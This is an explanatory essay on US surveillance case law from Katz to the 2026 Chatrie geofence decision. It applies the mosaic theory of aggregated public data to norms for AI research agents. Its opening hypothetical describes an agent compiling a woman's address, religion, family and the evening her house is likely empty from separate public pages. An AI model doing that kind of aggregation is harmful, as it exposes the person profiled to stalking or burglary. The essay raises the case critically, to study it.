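# Surveillance case law on aggregating public data as a source of norms for AI research agents

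## What is a search, and why was watching people in public not one?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own searches, reads the results and reports on them. Suppose a user gives one a woman's name and the town she lives in, and asks for everything public about her. The agent finds the county's record of her house purchase, her employer's staff page, the results of a running club that meets on Tuesday evenings, a church newsletter that thanks her for helping at a supper, and her sister's holiday photographs. Anyone may open any of these pages, but no single page contains everything in the agent's report, which gives her address, job, religion, family and the evening when her house is probably empty.

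Developers set limits for AI research agents in behavioral specifications, which are written statements of what an AI system should and should not do, used to train, instruct or test it. A rule that applies to each page separately permits an agent to compile a whole profile of a person from public pages, because each page is open. US courts have argued for years over whether police need a separate rule for combining public information in this way. They long held that the Constitution's limits on searches do not apply to watching what a person exposes to the public. Since 2010, some courts have held that those limits can apply to a long enough series of such observations, a view known as the mosaic theory. Understanding that theory requires knowing the older view, which rests on a handful of Supreme Court decisions from 1967 to 1988.

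### The Fourth Amendment and the Katz test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It also allows a warrant only on probable cause, backed by an oath, and only if the warrant specifies the place to search and the persons or things to seize. A detective who watches a house all week is searching for something in the ordinary sense of the word. In constitutional law, however, a search is a government act that the Amendment regulates, and much of what detectives do falls outside that definition.

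If an act is a search, it must be reasonable. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally must first get a warrant from a neutral magistrate by showing probable cause (good reason to think that the evidence is there). The warrant fixes the scope of the search in advance. Whether an act is a search is a separate question from whether it is lawful. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they got a robbery suspect's phone location data from Google, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made that search lawful. Courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful search. The trial judge in *Chatrie* thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under an exception for police who act in good faith.

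If an act is not a search, the Fourth Amendment does not require the police to have a warrant, probable cause or any particular reason for picking one person over another, and it does not limit how long they may continue. The Amendment also does not bind private parties, so it does not restrict a company's research agent, whether or not the agent's actions would count as a search if the police did them.

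For much of the twentieth century, the U.S. Supreme Court tied the word "search" to physical trespass. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), it held that agents who tapped a telephone line without entering the defendant's property had not conducted a search. *Katz v. United States* (1967) ended the trespass requirement. FBI agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning bets from Los Angeles to Miami and Boston. They attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and made six recordings, averaging three minutes each. The government argued that the device had not penetrated the booth, and that Katz was visible through the glass. The Court replied that Katz had meant to keep out "the uninvited ear", not people looking in. It said that a caller who closes the door and pays the toll may assume that his words will not be broadcast to the world.

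The agents recorded only while Katz was in the booth, and they stopped listening on the one occasion when they picked up somebody else. The Court accepted that a magistrate could have authorized exactly this surveillance, but it reversed the conviction because "this restraint was imposed by the agents themselves, not by a judicial officer". According to a footnote, the agents knew when to record because they had watched Katz beforehand and learned that he used the booth at about the same time each morning. The questions Katz put to the Court did not concern this earlier watching, and the justices mentioned it only to show how narrow the recording had been.

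Later courts took their test from Justice John Harlan's concurring opinion in *Katz*. Under that test, the Fourth Amendment protects a person who has shown an actual expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable. Lawyers shorten this to a "reasonable expectation of privacy", and a government act that intrudes on one is a search.

The public exposure rule also grew from the majority opinion. The Court wrote that "what a person knowingly exposes to the public" gets no Fourth Amendment protection, even if he exposes it in his own home or office. But it added in the next sentence that what a person tries to keep private may be protected even in a place open to everyone. Later opinions continued to cite both sentences. In a 1988 case about garbage, the majority quoted the first and the dissent quoted the second.

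### Roads, backyards and garbage

The leading case on movement in public is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983). The chemical company 3M had told Minnesota investigators that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals that could be used to make drugs. Officers learned that he was buying similar chemicals from a Minneapolis supplier. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform, which the supplier then sold to Armstrong. They followed the drum by eye and by radio to the house of a second man, Darryl Petschen, who drove it into Wisconsin and began making evasive turns. The officers gave up visual pursuit and lost the signal. About an hour later, a monitor in a helicopter picked it up again, now stationary, at a cabin belonging to Leroy Knotts. After three days of intermittent surveillance, the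 officers got a warrant and found a drug laboratory in the cabin, with enough chemicals to make 14 pounds of amphetamine.

No justice thought that following the drum was a search. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a majority of five, reasoned that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another. Petschen had "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" his direction, his stops and his final destination. Rehnquist said the beeper only sharpened the officers' senses, as a searchlight or a field glass would. The Court admitted that the officers would not have found the cabin with their eyes alone, but a police car trailing Petschen the whole way could have seen him arrive. The test was therefore whether somebody could have observed the movements from a public place, even if nobody had. Justice John Paul Stevens, one of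 four who agreed with the result but did not join the opinion, objected to its broad language about technology because *Katz* itself had held electronic eavesdropping to be a search.

Three years later, in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a fenced backyard. Police in Santa Clara had an anonymous tip that a man was growing marijuana there, but a six-foot outer fence and a ten-foot inner one blocked the view. Two officers hired a private plane, flew over at 1,000 feet and recognized the plants. The Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search, even though the yard counted legally as part of the home, because anyone flying over who glanced down could have seen the plants. A California court had distinguished a routine patrol that happens to notice something from a flight aimed at one particular yard. The majority rejected that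 distinction because the plants were equally visible from that height whatever the purpose of the flight.

Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting in *Ciraolo*, thought the observer's purpose was decisive. An ordinary air traveler gets at most "a fleeting, anonymous, and nondiscriminating glimpse" of the ground, and the chance that one would notice a private activity and connect it with a particular individual is too small to guard against. Powell observed that people who fence their yards rarely build roofs over them. This is a good objection to equating what a stranger might see with what an investigator sets out to see. But Powell did not extend it to public roads. He accepted *Knotts* and called comings and goings there public matters.

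The garbage case was *California v. Greenwood* (1988). An investigator in Laguna Beach, acting on reports of drug dealing, asked the regular trash collector to pick up Billy Greenwood's bags from the curb, keep them separate from other trash, and hand them over. The contents pointed to drug use, and police used this evidence to get a warrant for the house. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to two, that opening the bags was not a search. The majority wrote that Greenwood may well have expected nobody to look inside, but that society would not accept that expectation as reasonable, because bags at the curb are within reach of "animals, children, scavengers, snoops, and other members of the public" and because he had put them there for a stranger to take away.

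Justice William Brennan answered in dissent that Greenwood had exposed only the outsides of opaque, sealed bags. He argued that the possibility of a snoop doesn't end privacy in a trash bag, just as the possibility of a burglar doesn't end it in a house. He also stressed that a single bag reveals its owner's "eating, reading, and recreational habits" and can disclose details of health, finances, politics and love affairs. According to the dissent, police had gone through Greenwood's trash every week for two months and at least once more a month later. The majority opinion in *Greenwood* describes two of these collections and doesn't consider their number in its reasoning.

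That omission follows from the rule itself. A court imagines a member of the public at one spot and asks whether that person could have seen the thing in question. It does not need to ask whether any one person would ever have seen all of it. Under this rule, the woman's profile in the opening example raises no problem, since a stranger could have read each page.

### The home, the bank and the telephone company

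In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the use of beepers to monitor the inside of homes. Federal drug agents had learned that three men ordered 50 gallons of ether from an informant to extract cocaine from imported clothing, so they put a can containing a beeper into the shipment. The ether then passed through five houses and two storage lockers. The Court held that using the beeper to learn what was inside a private residence, where no one outside could see, was a search and required a warrant. An agent who walked in uninvited to check on the can would have searched the house, so learning the same fact by radio was also a search.

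In the rest of *Karo*, the justices judged each step of the surveillance separately. Handing over a can with a hidden beeper was not a search, because the transfer itself gave the agents no information. Tracing the ether to a storage facility was not an unlawful search either, because the beeper did not reveal which locker held it, and the agents found the locker by smell. Following the truck on the highway was permitted under *Knotts*. Only the readings from inside the house were an unlawful search. The Court struck them from the warrant application, but what remained was enough to justify the warrant, so the evidence was admissible. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), the law professor Orin Kerr calls this the sequential approach and says the Court had always used it until then.

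A separate line of cases deals with information that a person gives to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), firefighters found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey in a warehouse that Miller rented. Treasury agents then asked for his account records, and his bank turned them over without telling him, according to *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, by the privacy group EPIC. Prosecutors used copies of his checks to prove that he had rented a truck and bought radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe. These transactions looked innocent on their own but incriminating once connected to the still. The Supreme Court held that a depositor has no reasonable expectation of privacy in such records. By revealing his affairs to the bank, he takes the risk that the bank will pass them on, even if he revealed them for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep them confidential.

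In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this to the telephone. A man had robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then begun phoning her with threats. Police traced a car she had described to Michael Lee Smith. Without a warrant, they had the telephone company install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialed from a line but no sound. It recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's. The majority held that this was not a search because callers know they must give the number to the company, and a person has no legitimate expectation of privacy in information he "voluntarily turns over to ...". Smith argued that automatic switches, unlike a human operator, retained no information about local calls. The majority declined to make constitutional protection depend on a company's billing practices. Together, *Miller* and *Smith* make up the third-party doctrine,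 which the Court has since refused to extend to phone location records, most recently in *Chatrie*.

Two dissents in *Smith* have held up well. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that privacy is not "possessed absolutely or not at all", so someone who tells a bank or a phone company a fact for one purpose need not expect it to be shared with anyone else. He added that people do not really choose a risk if they can avoid it only by giving up the telephone. He also argued that if accepting a risk determined which expectations of privacy were reasonable, the government could shrink the Fourth Amendment by announcing that it would open the mail. Justice Potter Stewart noted that most subscribers were content to have their own number printed in a public directory, but he doubted that any would be happy to see a list of the numbers they had called made public, since it could reveal "the most intimate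 details of a person's life".

### What Knotts left undecided

Knotts's lawyers warned that, under the argument about public roads, the police could keep any citizen under twenty-four-hour surveillance without a judge's knowledge, because tracking by beeper would never be a search. The Court replied in *Knotts* that it had "never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality" and would not begin now. In some tension with this, it added that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever came about, there would be time enough to decide whether "different constitutional principles" applied.

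In 1983 the Court could easily put off the question of dragnet surveillance. The beeper had a short range, and the officers lost it within a single journey and needed a helicopter to find it again. Watching one suspect around the clock took a team, and watching everyone was impossible. The Court did not explain what it meant by a dragnet. The word most naturally suggests surveillance of many people at once, but the Court was answering a complaint about surveillance of "any citizen", which could equally describe one person whom the police follow day and night for weeks. The justices also gave no hint of what the different principles might be, or of how a court could apply them to a long series of observations after holding that each observation on its own was not a search.

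## How did courts come to count public observations together?

The idea that harmless facts can become sensitive in combination entered American law through disputes over government secrets. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from federal agencies, with exceptions such as national security and personal privacy. Some people asked intelligence agencies for details that looked trivial. The agencies answered that a foreign spy service might already have related facts, and that one more could complete the picture. Lawyers called this argument the mosaic theory long before anyone applied the name to the Fourth Amendment.

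The Supreme Court accepted the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA program of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behavior. The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names, and also the institutions' names, because an outsider could use those to identify the researchers. The Court wrote that a detail might look "trivial to the uninformed" but still matter to someone with "a broad view of the scene". In a 2005 history of the theory in the *Yale Law Journal*, David Pozen judged it essentially valid but found that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove, and more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. Judges can check little of an agency's claim if the agency doesn't have to say which other pieces an adversary holds.

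### United States v. Maynard

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, used this reasoning against the government. The FBI and city police suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. They got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on his Jeep within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. Agents attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. For 28 days it reported the Jeep's position to within 50 to 100 feet, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. Prosecutors admitted that the agents had broken the terms of the warrant but argued that they had never needed one. A jury convicted Jones of conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison. The case is named after the club's manager, Lawrence Maynard, who appealed alongside Jones, but only Jones challenged the tracking.

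The U.S. Department of Justice relied on *Knotts* and read the "dragnet" practices left open there as mass surveillance. The appeals panel quoted the brief of Knotts's lawyers, who had warned that police could monitor any person "for any length of time", and concluded that *Knotts* had settled only the case of a single journey of about 100 miles. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had already allowed long GPS tracking, in one case over four months. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the panel, replied that the defendants in two of those cases had never argued that duration mattered, and one had conceded the point.

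The panel then asked whether Jones had exposed a month of movements to the public, and first considered actual exposure. Ginsburg wrote that the right test is what "a reasonable person expects another might actually do", not what another person could lawfully do. He found this test in cases that had seemed to favor the police. The Supreme Court had allowed the flight over the backyard in *Ciraolo* partly because air travel at 1,000 feet was routine. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), where police looked into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet, five justices thought that whether this was a search depended largely on how often other people flew that low. In *Bond v. United States* (2000), the Court held that a bus passenger expects others to handle his bag, but not to squeeze it to find out what is inside, as a Border Patrol agent had done.

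By this test, a passerby might well see Jones drive to the market and might even follow him there. But the chance that a stranger would follow him again the next day and continue for four weeks was "essentially nil".

This reading of the older cases is contestable. The decision in *Knotts* depended on what an observer could have seen, whether or not anyone looked. A few months after *Maynard*, a federal judge in Massachusetts upheld 11 days of GPS tracking, reasoning that the test is what a stranger "feasibly could" do. *Ciraolo* supports both sides because the Court relied on both what was routine and what was possible.

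The panel's second answer was that Jones had not constructively exposed his movements as a whole by exposing each trip. Constructive exposure means that the law treats something as exposed even if nobody actually sees it. Prosecutors had not separately argued that Jones's movements were exposed in this sense, but the panel considered the argument and rejected it because a month of movements "reveals far more" than the individual trips do.

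The panel's main precedent was another FOIA case. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists had asked the FBI for rap sheets, which are compiled records of a person's arrests and convictions. Although the individual events were matters of public record, the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold the rap sheets because people had a privacy interest in the compilation that was distinct from any interest in the individual records. The Court referred to the "practical obscurity" of such information, meaning that public records stay largely private when they are scattered and hard to gather. The Department had won that case, and the panel now used it against the Department. It is a good precedent for the claim that compiling public records affects privacy, but a weaker one for the Fourth Amendment, since the justices were interpreting a privacy exception in a statute.

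Ginsburg also cited *Smith v. Maryland*, where the justices had discussed whether callers expect the telephone company to keep a list of the numbers they dial. *Smith* gives his argument less support, because the Court found no search in that case. He then quoted *CIA v. Sims* and remarked that the government itself often invoked a "mosaic theory" to protect national security information.

The opinion is most persuasive in explaining how a series of trips can reveal more than a single trip, a contrast Ginsburg described as one between "a day in the life and a way of life". One visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later changes what an observer can infer from it. Someone who knows all of a man's travels can work out whether he drinks heavily, goes to church every week, is having an affair or is receiving medical treatment. The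 places he never goes and breaks in his routine are also informative.

At Jones's own trial, the prosecutor told jurors to look for "the pattern" in the tracking data. Jones would say on the phone that he was ten minutes away, and the tracker would then place his Jeep at a Maryland house where police later found 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash. The government pointed to no drug transaction involving Jones and no evidence that he had ever possessed drugs. The repeated trips, together with his phone records, tied him to the house, and the panel reversed his conviction because it found the GPS data essential to the case. Having relied on the pattern at trial, the government could not easily argue that a month of trips revealed no more than each trip did on its own.

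Besides lack of exposure, the *Katz* test also requires an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and the panel looked to state law for evidence of one. California had made it a crime for anyone except the police to track a person electronically, and its legislature had declared that secret tracking violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Several other states penalized the use of trackers and required police to get a warrant. Ginsburg granted that these laws were perhaps not conclusive evidence of what the nation as a whole accepts.

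The Department warned that the panel's reasoning would also prohibit following a suspect by eye. The panel left that question open but explained why it rarely comes up. Watching someone continuously for a week takes several officers, and an agent on Jones's case had testified that "physical surveillance is actually hard". By contrast, an extra day, week or month of GPS tracking costs almost nothing.

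Orin Kerr gave the idea its Fourth Amendment name the same day in a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment*, which called the decision potentially revolutionary. When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented, joined by three colleagues, including the future Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh. He wrote that if a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, then any number of zeros still adds up to zero. The panel had in effect already rejected that premise, because in its view a month of trips revealed information that no single trip did.

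### United States v. Jones

The government asked for review, and in *United States v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result. But the justices split over whether the search was attaching the device or monitoring the Jeep for four weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, decided the case on property grounds. The government had "physically occupied private property for the purpose of obtaining information", and Scalia had no doubt that the people who adopted the Fourth Amendment would have called that a search. *Katz* had added a privacy test to the old trespass rule without abolishing it. *Knotts* was different because the beeper was already in the drum, with the seller's consent, when the buyer took the drum away. On this reasoning, tracking for much less than 28 days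 would also have been a search. Scalia left open whether the same surveillance without a trespass would be unconstitutional. He added that, under the Court's existing cases, a large team could apparently follow a man by eye for four weeks without violating the Constitution.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three colleagues, thought the majority should have focused on the long tracking instead of the trespass. He argued that attaching a small, light object to the bottom of a car harms nobody, and that a trespass rule would give no protection if the government persuaded carmakers to build a tracker into every vehicle. He would have used the *Katz* test alone, and he based his answer on what police had been able to do in the past. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant surveillance would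 have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important case could have justified the expense. People therefore expected that the police would not, and for the most part could not, secretly record every movement of a car for a very long time.

Alito therefore concluded that short monitoring on public streets was acceptable, but that longer GPS monitoring "in investigations of most offenses" was a search. He did not say how much collection turns observation into a search, but he wrote that the police had surely crossed that threshold "before the 4-week mark" and that officers who were unsure in another case could always get a warrant. He left open the question of extraordinary offenses, for which police might have carried out long surveillance with older methods.

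Scalia attacked these qualifications. He wrote that no precedent made the existence of a search depend on the crime under investigation, and that Alito had not explained why four weeks was too long or why a big cocaine conspiracy was not extraordinary. He asked how the test would apply to two days of monitoring a suspected seller of stolen electronics, or six months of monitoring a suspected terrorist. The exception for grave crimes does follow from Alito's premise. If people's expectations of privacy come from what police could afford, they should vary with what police would have been willing to spend. But Alito partly admitted an awkward consequence of the same premise, which is that technology changes expectations and people may come to accept less privacy as inevitable. He thought legislatures were better placed than courts to draw detailed lines.

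Justice Sonia Sotomayor provided the fifth vote for Scalia's opinion and also wrote separately. She agreed with Alito about long-term tracking but also worried about short-term tracking because of what a precise record of someone's travels can reveal. Quoting a New York court, she listed trips to "the psychiatrist, the plastic surgeon, the abortion clinic," as well as union meetings, places of worship and a gay bar. The government can keep such a record and search it years later. GPS tracking is also cheap and secret, so it avoids two ordinary checks on the police: limited resources and community hostility.

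Sotomayor would therefore have asked whether people reasonably expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that lets it learn their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will". She would not have treated it as decisive that officers could lawfully have gathered the same facts by tailing someone. She also suggested reconsidering the third-party doctrine, which she called "ill suited to the digital age". She doubted that people would accept letting the government get, without a warrant, a list of every website they had visited in the past week, month or year.

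In *Jones*, Scalia's majority of five held that the trespass, combined with the gathering of information, was a search. By SCOTUSblog's count, a second group of five, Alito's four and Sotomayor, concluded that long-term monitoring violated a reasonable expectation of privacy whatever technology the police used. But Sotomayor, who also joined Scalia's opinion, wrote that the trespass made it unnecessary to resolve the harder questions, and only Scalia's opinion was the opinion of the Court. Lower courts could therefore predict how five justices would vote on a case without a trespass, but they had no rule to apply. David Gray and Danielle Keats Citron, in *A Shattered Looking Glass* (2013), called the case a "landmark non-decision".

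Even so, the FBI's general counsel soon told a law school audience that the concurrences were causing turmoil inside the bureau, as Kerr reports in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. Kerr observes that neither concurrence analyzed the theory at length, and the first lower courts to consider it were divided. A federal court in Maryland rejected it in 2012 for records of a phone's past locations.

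### Carpenter v. United States

The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) considered those phone records in *Carpenter v. United States*, which it decided by five votes to four. A phone that is switched on keeps connecting to nearby antennas, called cell sites, and each connection creates a time-stamped record that wireless companies keep for their own business purposes. The FBI was investigating a string of store robberies in Michigan and Ohio, and a confessed robber had given agents his accomplices' phone numbers, including Timothy Carpenter's. Prosecutors got court orders for Carpenter's records under the Stored Communications Act, which required them to show only reasonable grounds for thinking the records relevant, a lower standard than probable cause.

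According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States*, one order was for 152 days of records from the carrier MetroPCS, which produced 127. The other was for seven days of records from Sprint, which produced two, from a period when the phone was roaming in northeastern Ohio. Together the records contained 12,898 location points, about 101 a day. Prosecutors used them to place Carpenter's phone near four of the robberies.

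No officer had touched Carpenter's property, so Scalia's trespass rule could not decide the case. Chief Justice John Roberts had joined Scalia's opinion in *Jones* without writing separately. He now wrote for the majority that the concurring justices in *Jones* had already recognized that individuals have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". This made the view that five justices had expressed across two opinions part of the Court's reasoning. Alito, who had written the longer of those opinions, dissented. He argued that ordering a company to produce its own records is different from searching its customer.

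Roberts summed up his reasons as the "deeply revealing nature" of the records, their "depth, breadth, and comprehensive reach", and the "inescapable and automatic" way in which companies collect them. The records were revealing because people carry their phones nearly everywhere, including into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, where a car cannot go. They were comprehensive because companies kept them on every customer for up to five years. Police could therefore cheaply look up the past movements of a person they had no reason to watch at the time. Collection was inescapable and automatic because few people can manage without a phone, and a phone generates the records without its owner doing anything. For that reason the Court also refused to extend the third-party doctrine to these records. In its view, Carpenter had not shared his location with the company in the way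 a depositor shares a check with a bank.

The records were much less precise than the tracker on Jones's Jeep. Each one placed the phone in an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. But the majority said police could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of where Carpenter had been. As in *Maynard*, the government's own use of the data at trial counted against its claim that the data showed little.

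*Carpenter* gives only limited support for counting public observations together, because a phone record covers time indoors as well as on the street, and no bystander could have assembled one. According to Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), Roberts's opinion did not cover ordinary surveillance tools such as security cameras, other business records that might incidentally reveal location, or collection for foreign affairs and national security. Nor did it cover real-time phone tracking or "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to one cell site during some period.

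The Court held in a footnote that getting seven days of these records was a search, and it declined to decide whether some shorter period might be free of Fourth Amendment limits. The seven-day figure came from the order to Sprint. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, asked why the seven days the government had requested mattered more than the two it received, and why the figure was not ten, three or one. The majority gave no reason beyond the facts of the case. The seven-day line stood until *Chatrie*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to set any minimum for phone location data.

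The footnote has made it hard to say whether *Carpenter* adopted the mosaic theory. The Court judged the records as a group, as the theory requires, but declined to say that a smaller group was permissible, so even a single record might be enough. In *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* (2021), Wilson proposes a reading that fits both facts, in which a court first asks whether a type of data could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy once aggregated, and then whether the police obtained enough of it in the particular case. The concurring justices in *Jones* had considered only the 28 days in front of them. Wilson's reading fits the order of Roberts's argument, since he discusses what phone records can reveal before he turns to Carpenter's. It is also practical, because officers can know the type of data before they request it.

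### Duration, revealingness and lost practical limits

Judges in these cases relied on several ideas at once without always separating them. The simplest is duration, the idea that police may watch someone for a while but not for too long. Alito's four weeks and the seven days in *Carpenter* are both measures of it. Another is how much the finished record reveals about a person, which underlies Ginsburg's discussion of constructive exposure and Sotomayor's list of private destinations. A third is the loss of the practical limits that the expense of surveillance once imposed. Alito based people's expectations of privacy on those limits, and Sotomayor valued them as a check on abuse.

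A record's duration, how much it reveals, and how much it cost to make usually support the same conclusion. Longer records tend to reveal more and used to cost more to make, so duration can roughly stand in for the other two. In *Carpenter*, the government had obtained months of revealing data at almost no expense, so the Court did not need to say which feature mattered most.

These rationales can easily lead to different results in the same case, however. Suppose that detectives suspect a shopkeeper of selling stolen phones. They follow him in unmarked cars for four weeks, working in shifts, without a tracker or phone records. They learn that he prays at a mosque on Fridays, sees a psychiatrist every other Wednesday, and spends some nights with a woman who is not his wife. A judge concerned with duration or with what the detectives learned would call this a search. A judge concerned with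 the loss of practical limits would not, because the department still had to pay for every hour of the watch. Scalia thought the existing cases permitted such surveillance, and the *Maynard* panel declined to rule on it.

The answers change if the detectives instead spend six weeks reading the built-in tracker on his delivery van, which only drives to one warehouse and back. The surveillance is long and costs almost nothing, but they learn hardly anything about him from it.

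Or the police might ask for a precise record of where his phone was on one afternoon last month, and find that he went from the psychiatrist's office to a divorce lawyer's. A few hours are too short to matter if the test is duration, but two stops may be enough if the test is how much the record reveals. The test of whether technology has removed a practical limit on the police gives no clear answer. The police could always afford to follow a man for an afternoon, which suggests that they gained little from the technology. But no detective was following him last month, and before companies kept such records, the police could not have recovered his movements that afternoon however much they spent.

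## What did the Supreme Court change in Chatrie v. United States?

In *Carpenter*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether police could get less than seven days of phone location data free of Fourth Amendment limits. It answered that question eight years later in *Chatrie*, a case about two hours of data.

### From 19 phones to three names

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and took $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a cell phone, but the police could learn nothing else about him. On June 14 they applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time. Police usually seek a phone's records because they already suspect its owner, but here they wanted the records in order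 to find a suspect.

Google had the data because more than 500 million people had turned on its Location History feature. It logged a phone's position every two minutes or so, using GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell sites, even if the owner was not using the phone. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. As the number of warrants grew, Google worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement, which the Midlothian warrant followed.

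At the first step, Google listed, without names, all 19 phones that were within 150 meters of the credit union between 4:20 and 5:20 p.m. At the second, officers chose nine of these, and Google supplied their movements from 3:50 to 5:50, both inside and outside that 150-meter circle. At the third, officers chose three, and Google handed over the users' names, email addresses and phone numbers. One of the users was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it.

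Chatrie pleaded guilty after the trial judge refused to exclude the data, then appealed, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). In 2024 a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, held that no search had occurred, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full court reheard the case, split seven to seven on that question, and affirmed his conviction in one sentence.

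On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority of five, with Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Kavanaugh joined her opinion although, as an appeals judge, he had joined the dissent that compared public trips to zeros. Gorsuch agreed only with the result. Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented for different reasons. Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion arguing that the Court should never have taken the case. Barrett did not object to taking it and had "no quarrel with" *Carpenter*, but thought that *Carpenter* did not protect movements in public that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed.

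### Why two hours of data was a search

Kagan treated the case as a stronger version of *Carpenter*. Location History was much more precise than the phone company records in *Carpenter*. It could place a phone within about 20 meters, and it typically recorded a location 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the phone company records. It could also estimate elevation, and so distinguish a visit to a first-floor doctor's office from one to a tenth-floor apartment.

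Like the records in *Carpenter*, the database was complete and covered past movements, so police did not have to decide beforehand whom to follow. They could pick a crime scene, a protest march or a private house and look up whoever had been there. Kagan added that people consult and edit their Location History as a kind of journal, which makes it more like their email or calendar than a phone company's records.

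The government mostly did not contest these points and argued that two hours was too short to matter. It said in its brief that a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit. Kagan answered that even short monitoring can reveal a great deal, and referred to Sotomayor's list of sensitive destinations in *Jones*. A geofence also lets police start from the destination, by drawing the circle around an abortion clinic, a gun show or a political rally and seeing who was there. Because police do not choose the two hours at random, the data can be revealing even though most two-hour periods of someone's life are dull.

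Kagan then argued more broadly that the Court had never treated the Fourth Amendment as applying only once an intrusion "goes too far", a phrase from a 1922 case about when regulating property amounts to taking it. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court had held that measuring the heat coming from a house was a search even though the device showed nothing intimate. It reasoned that an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the Court had found a search even though the six recordings totaled only 18 minutes.

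These precedents show that even a small intrusion into something protected is a search. They involve a house and a private phone call, which are protected from the first second, so they are less helpful when a single observation is lawful and the dispute is about a thousand of them.

The argument based on the database does not have this weakness. Police could choose any two hours from a record of everywhere a person had been. Kagan saw the danger in access to the whole record, which she called "a virtual panopticon", after the prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. Picking out the useful hours afterward was convenient for the police and did little to restrain them.

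The government also relied on *Knotts*, where the Court held that following a beeper for hours was not a search. Kagan distinguished that case because the beeper was rudimentary and the officers had used it only to follow a car on public roads. Phones go indoors with their owners, and *Karo* had held that tracking even a beeper inside a home was a search. At oral argument, the government's lawyer conceded that two hours of tracking a person into a private residence would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. The majority replied that whether police have conducted a search cannot depend on what they find, because they do not know that when they begin.

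In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) sided with the government, arguing that Chatrie had no Fourth Amendment claim because he had opted in to Location History. But he urged the Court not to rely on how short the period was.

### Footnote 9

In a footnote, Kagan listed questions that courts would face if police had a free allowance of location data. At what point would collection become a search: two hours, six hours, one day or six days? How often would the allowance reset? If the limit were six hours, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon, and then from 12:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m.? And if state and federal agents were both investigating a crime, as they could have been here, would the allowance double?

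Scalia had put the first question to Alito in *Jones*. The other two are harder because, even with an exact number, somebody must decide which requests belong together and which investigators count as one. A legislature could simply set a rule, such as six hours per suspect in any 30 days across all agencies, but a court that decides one case at a time has no obvious source for such figures. A cap on what a research agent may collect about one person would raise the same questions, with sessions and users in place of requests and investigators.

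Alito agreed that a limit based on duration would be hard to draw, but blamed *Carpenter* for making one necessary. He also argued that the majority had only replaced that difficulty with another. Bank records can show which churches and political groups a person gives money to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, yet under *Miller* police can still get them without a warrant. He asked whether the majority's rule would protect Amazon purchases, Google searches, Venmo payments, or location data from a service like Apple Pay. This is a good objection, because officers need not count hours under that rule but must know whether the data is of a protected kind, and the opinion identifies only one kind for certain.

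### Consent, property and an officer on foot

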